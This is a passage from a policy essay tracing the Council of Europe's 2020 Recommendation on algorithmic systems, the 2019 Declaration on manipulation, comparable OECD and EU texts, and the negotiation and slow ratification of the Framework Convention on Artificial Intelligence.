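The European Union has since made some of the choices that Yeung left to politics, though only for its own members. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective, so a manufacturer cannot avoid liability simply because the product learned the behaviour itself. If technical complexity makes a defect too difficult to prove, the court can presume one as long as the claimant shows that it is likely.

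The Directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or loss of privacy on their own. If the woman could link her wrist injury to a defect, she could claim compensation from the supplier for the injury, but not for her night in the cell.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who had to prove fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed a link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore still depend mostly on national law, as they did when Yeung wrote.

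### Four findings and a "reinvigoration"

Yeung ended the study with four findings:

1. States need effective ways to prevent violations, because these systems work quickly and at scale, and many violations cause no tangible harm.
2. Responsibility for rights violations is strict, while the rules for tangible harm are a policy choice that states should make openly and democratically.
3. Research into auditing algorithms and building human rights into their design deserves support, and should involve lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers.
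4. Voluntary ethics codes are not enough, so independent authorities need the resources and powers to investigate and punish violations.

The case for prevention holds up even if responsibility is less strict than Yeung thought. If an algorithm treats a million people slightly unfairly, none of them has much reason to go to court. Yeung suggests collective complaints as a partial solution.

She also thought some of the damage falls outside individual rights. Constant profiling and prediction could wear away the conditions that let people think and choose freely, even if no single person could prove a violation. She wanted human rights law to protect these "socio-technical foundations". The worry is reasonable, but she offers no test for when the foundations have weakened, and she acknowledges no institution monitors them.

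According to the minutes of the committee's March 2019 meeting, members wanted the study to make clear that its main goal was a "reinvigoration" of human rights protection, not an overhaul. They accepted that it could go further than the Recommendation because it was independent expert work and set no standards. The study's appendix does go further, raising the possibility of a new human rights convention for the digital age and outright bans on the most dangerous applications. The members had also asked for proposals to be as concrete as possible, but many of the items in the appendix only invite governments to "consider" something, and Yeung states that none of them is a recommendation.

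### The Declaration on manipulation

By then, the Council of Europe's *Declaration by the Committee of Ministers on the manipulative capabilities* (2019) had addressed one threat to free choice. The ministers adopted it on 13 February 2019 without changing the expert committee's draft.

The ministers warned that machine learning can predict people's choices and also influence their emotions and thoughts, sometimes subliminally. Its users can infer intimate details about people from readily available data, identify their weaknesses and target them individually. The ministers feared that this would damage people's ability to form opinions and make decisions independently, and eventually democracy. They cited no studies and described the effects as "underexplored".

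They named three marks of unacceptable manipulation, any one of which is enough:

- it is subliminal;
- it exploits existing vulnerabilities or cognitive biases;
- it encroaches on the independence and authenticity of a person's decisions.

These are too broad to serve as a legal test. A hotel website with a countdown clock exploits a cognitive bias, for example, and deciding whether a choice is "authentic" is no easier than deciding whether someone has manipulated it. The ministers seem to have recognised this, since they asked states to hold public debates on where to draw the line between persuasion and manipulation. They also encouraged states to:

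- give the problem attention at senior level, because it often falls between the mandates of different authorities;
- consider protections for data that go beyond privacy and personal data;
- ensure effective legal guarantees against manipulation;
- teach people how much data their devices and online platforms collect and what others use it for.

For elections, the ministers wanted voters to have comparable information from across the political spectrum and to know about "political redlining", the practice of campaigning only to the people most likely to be influenced.

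Later experiments give mixed support to the fear of personalised persuasion. Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), assigned 900 people to short online debates against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Some opponents received basic details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 had no clear advantage over human opponents without those details, but with them it was more persuasive in 64.4% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie.

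Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), found much less benefit from personalisation. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training models to be persuasive increased their effect by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. Personalising the arguments shifted opinions by an average of less than one additional percentage point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

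On this evidence, the ministers were right to worry about persuasion by machines but probably overemphasised micro-targeting. Neither team tested subliminal influence or the effect of years of tailored news feeds, so we don't know whether those fears are justified. The loss of accuracy also shows a gap in the Declaration, since none of its three marks mentions deception.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans systems that do so by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This is close to the legal guarantee the ministers asked for, but both bans apply only where the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that shifted many voters' opinions slightly might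 not fall under either ban, although it is the kind of influence on democracy that the ministers had in mind.

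## How the Recommendation compares with other texts and what led to the treaty

The Recommendation was one of several non-binding texts on AI from the same period. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, exactly a year before the ministers adopted the Recommendation. The European Commission had appointed the group's 52 experts, but the Guidelines do not bind the Commission or any government. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles, which it revised in May 2024.

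The Council of Europe knew the EU group's work well. Jan Kleijssen, its director for the information society, was its observer in that group, according to the minutes of MSI-AUT's second meeting. Yeung and Floridi were members of both the EU group and MSI-AUT.

| | Recommendation | OECD Principles | EU Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopted it | Governments of 47 states | Governments of the OECD countries and six others | The experts themselves |
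| Who should follow it | States and companies | Governments and everyone who develops or operates AI | Everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI |
| Starting point | Existing human rights law | Shared values, including economic growth as well as human rights | Four ethical principles based on fundamental rights |
| What it covers | Algorithmic systems, whether or not they learn | AI systems | AI systems |
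| Impact assessment | Mandatory if the risk is high | Continuous risk management, which since 2024 explicitly includes risks to human rights | Before development, if the system could harm fundamental rights |
| When to refuse a system | Public bodies: if they cannot mitigate a significant risk | No rule, but people should be able to override, repair or shut down harmful systems | If there is no ethically acceptable trade-off |
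| Remedies | Explanation, hearing, review, non-automated decision, access to a court | Enough information to challenge an output | Accessible ways to obtain redress |
| Follow-up | Governments report, with no deadline | An OECD committee reports after five years | A checklist for self-assessment |

The Recommendation offers the most to someone harmed by a system. Under it, the claimant in the invented example who was wrongly flagged for benefit fraud should get a hearing and the possibility of a non-automated decision. Under the OECD Principles, she should get enough information to challenge the result, but they don't specify who must hear her challenge. The EU experts wanted her to have redress but left the details to others.

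Much of this difference comes from whether a text starts from human rights law or from a list of principles. Human rights law already has rules on who owes what to whom, when a state may restrict a right and what a victim can claim. Principles first have to be turned into rules, and people do this in very different ways. Two consultants reviewed 116 documents on ethical AI for the Council of Europe, and its *Feasibility Study* (2021) summarises their findings. The documents shared generic principles but differed sharply on what to do in practice. Transparency was the most common principle, yet it was unclear whether it meant publishing source code, opening training data to auditors or something else. The Recommendation only partly improves on this, because B.4.1 lists what should be transparent, including a system's basic criteria and methods, but not how to disclose it.

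An engineer would probably find the EU Guidelines more useful, because they include a checklist and MSI-AUT produced no comparable tool. The experts turned their four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) into seven requirements, and those into checklist questions on topics such as fallback plans and resistance to attack. They also accepted that the requirements can conflict, and asked developers to document the trade-offs they make.

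The OECD Principles have two advantages over the Recommendation: their reach and their definition of AI. The United States and Japan supported the Principles from the start, and the G20, which includes China, endorsed a version of them in June 2019. Since November 2023, the OECD has defined an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Because it includes "content", this definition clearly covers chatbots and image generators, which the Recommendation covers only by implication.

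*The Emergence of (New) Digital Human Rights* argues that people may respect non-binding rules that have enough authority, which depends on who created the rules and how. By that standard, the EU Guidelines should have been the weakest of the three texts, since no government adopted them. But the EU could legislate, and its lawmakers referred to all seven of the Guidelines' requirements in the preamble to the AI Act.

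### From Helsinki to a negotiating committee

The Council of Europe started moving towards binding rules before MSI-AUT had finished. In September 2018, when the members had only a first draft, Kleijssen told them that the organisation was preparing a high-level conference on AI. The conference took place in Helsinki on 26 and 27 February 2019, two weeks after the ministers adopted the Declaration. According to Digital Watch's *Human rights & AI wrongs* (2019), Kleijssen told a UN internet forum that November that the 47 governments had agreed in May to start work on legal frameworks for AI.

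On 11 September 2019 the ministers set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain. MSI-AUT's last meeting began twelve days later. CAHAI first met in November, five months before the ministers adopted the Recommendation.

CAHAI agreed its feasibility study in December 2020. Its members accepted that existing law already applied to AI, but they saw several gaps:

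- existing rights are worded broadly, so it can be hard to tell what they require of an AI system;
- no law explicitly guarantees some important principles, such as human oversight and technical robustness;
- courts can help a person whose rights a system has violated, but are less able to deal with damage to elections or institutions;
- different rules in different countries create uncertainty for companies and hamper trade.

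They concluded that a new framework could contain binding provisions. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) were blunter in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law*, a guide to the study for general readers: "A new legal framework is needed." The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, had also called for a binding instrument that October.

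CAHAI criticized non-binding ethics guidelines because following them depends entirely on goodwill. The same criticism could apply to much of the Recommendation, especially the part on companies, which suggests that texts like MSI-AUT's were not enough without a treaty.

A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) negotiated the treaty from 2022 to 2024. The 46 member states remaining after Russia's expulsion took part, along with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan. The ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024.

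### How much came from MSI-AUT

The search for a treaty began before the Recommendation was finished, so the finished text could not have prompted it. The Declaration and Yeung's drafts were available early enough to have contributed, but the order of events does not show that they did.

There is better evidence that MSI-AUT influenced the reasoning that followed. CAHAI cited all three of the committee's texts on algorithms in its feasibility study. In deciding how to define AI, it considered the Recommendation's definition of algorithmic systems and noted that the Declaration contains no definitions. It also listed both texts in its survey of the Council of Europe's earlier work. It made the most use of Yeung's study, citing it as evidence that existing human rights law does not give people comprehensive protection, which was a step in the argument for a treaty.

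But CAHAI had plenty of other material. Its survey covers the Council of Europe's work under eleven headings, from cybercrime to youth policy, with one paragraph on MSI-AUT's field. The other texts included a 2018 charter on AI in the courts and ten recommendations on AI that the Commissioner for Human Rights, an independent official of the organisation, issued in May 2019.

Some passages of the feasibility study also resemble the Recommendation. CAHAI warned that even a tiny error rate can harm thousands of people when a system operates at scale, and that software can affect privacy without processing personal data. It also wanted states to consider prohibitions where the risk is significant and it is very uncertain whether the harm can be reversed, which is close to the precautionary approach in A.15. But all of these ideas were widely discussed by 2020, so the resemblance is weak evidence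 that CAHAI borrowed them from the Recommendation.

Several people worked on both the Recommendation and the treaty. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the CDMSI while it reviewed MSI-AUT's drafts, chaired the CAI from 2022 to 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *Summary of the exchange of views with external independent experts* (2024). Alessandro Mantelero, the data protection committee's expert at MSI-AUT's meetings, wrote the review of binding international law that CAHAI used in its study. Francesca Fanucci attended MSI-AUT for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and later took part in the treaty talks. All three knew the Recommendation, but Mantelero and Fanucci had wanted changes to it that they did not get, so they may also have brought their objections to the treaty work.

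The Recommendation can fairly be called a "precursor" of the treaty in the sense that the people preparing the treaty consulted it, but it was not a first draft. The treaty's preamble mentions several human rights treaties and Convention 108 but not the Recommendation, and the negotiators took their definition of AI almost word for word from the OECD.

### What the negotiators kept and dropped

| Subject | Recommendation | Framework Convention | Change |
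|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Algorithmic systems, whether or not they learn | AI systems that infer outputs from their input (Article 2) | Narrower |
| Impact assessment | Throughout a system's life, with independent expert review if the risk is high | Throughout a system's life, but with no requirement of independent review (Article 16) | Kept in part |
| Contesting a decision | Explanation, hearing, review and the possibility of a non-automated decision | Enough information to contest the decision, and a way to complain to an authority (Article 14) | Kept in part |
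| Private companies | Guidelines for all companies | Full duties for companies acting for the state; each party chooses how to deal with the rest (Article 3) | Weaker |
| Refusal and bans | States should require the refusal of certain systems | States must assess whether they need a ban or moratorium (Article 16) | Weaker |
| Reporting | No deadline | Within two years of joining, then regularly (Article 24) | Stronger |

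The first change reverses a deliberate choice by MSI-AUT's members, who had wanted to cover more than machine learning, as had CAHAI. The treaty's negotiators explained that their definition leaves out simpler software that only follows rules written by people. If the invented city scored claimants with a fixed list of rules, the Recommendation would apply and the treaty probably would not, although the claimant could lose her benefits under either kind of system.

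If the city used machine learning, the treaty would require it to document the system, and she should receive enough information to contest the decision. But the treaty does not mention a non-automated decision. It also requires remedies only "to the extent" that a state's international obligations do. In Europe the Convention already guarantees an effective remedy for violations of its rights, so this clause may add little.

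The treaty goes less far on bans than either the Recommendation or CAHAI's suggestions. CAHAI had named possible "red lines", including social scoring, covert manipulation by AI, and remote biometric recognition that risks leading to mass surveillance. The treaty bans no specific uses and leaves each state to decide which are incompatible with human rights. Its closest provision to the Declaration on manipulation is Article 5, which requires states to seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely.

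How the treaty applies to companies already varies. According to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors. The EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures", without specifying them. An insurer that scored its customers for fraud could therefore face detailed rules in one country and much vaguer ones in another. The Recommendation sets the same expectations for companies everywhere but is not binding.

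Unlike the Recommendation, the treaty also exempts activities that protect national security, although these must still respect international law. Fanucci told Reuters in September 2024 that the treaty's principles and obligations were so broad and full of caveats that she doubted they offered legal certainty or could be enforced effectively.

Her criticism is reasonable, but a vague obligation can still be worth more than a detailed but non-binding request, because states that join the treaty must set up or designate oversight bodies and answer to the other parties for what they have done. Schneider defended the general wording as a way of keeping the treaty usable as technology changes. Some of the missing detail is now in HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems. The CAI adopted it in November 2024, and like the Recommendation, it is not binding. B.5.1 of the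 Recommendation had asked states to develop this kind of guidance together.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Eunews reported that Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General of the Council of Europe, hoped ratifications would follow quickly. The first came 20 months later, when the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

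As of December 2026 the EU is still the only party to have ratified the treaty, which is not in force. It has 21 signatories: the EU, 15 Council of Europe member states, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. According to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty enters into force a little over three months after five parties have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more parties ratified in December, the treaty could not take effect before April 2027.

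None of the 27 EU countries has signed in its own name, so the three member states will probably have to come from the 15 that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Until it takes effect, the treaty, like the Recommendation, gives nobody an enforceable right.

### The Recommendation since 2020

The Council of Europe now has a drafting group on human rights and AI, which first met in September 2024. The *Compilation of written contributions and presentations received from experts* (2024) from that meeting contains nine items, none of them devoted to the Recommendation. They include presentations on the treaty, Convention 108, HUDERIA and the charter on AI in the courts, which, like the Recommendation, is not binding.

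This is a little surprising, because two of the experts discussed the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a real case much like the invented city's. The Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm that disproportionately flagged people without Dutch nationality for fraud, and many faced wrongful penalties.

One of those experts, Alberto Quintavalla of Erasmus University Rotterdam, also discussed non-binding guidelines on companies' responsibility for human rights, the approach behind Part C. He thought they were too recent for anyone to have established their effect.

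Another committee, MSI-AI, has continued MSI-AUT's work and started drafting guidelines on generative AI and freedom of expression in 2024. The Council of Europe still issues recommendations on AI alongside the treaty. It announced one on education in September 2026, according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*.

The European Court of Human Rights can hear complaints about AI without either text. In its feasibility study, CAHAI wrote that the Court had no case law specifically on AI and that it knew of no relevant pending case. But a Russian protester, Nikolay Glukhin, had already applied to the Court that year. The police had used facial recognition to find and arrest him after he demonstrated alone on the Moscow metro. In July 2023 the Court ruled that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression under the Convention.

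It is less clear what difference the Recommendation has made to national law and practice. It is also unclear how many governments have reported on it, as the ministers asked.
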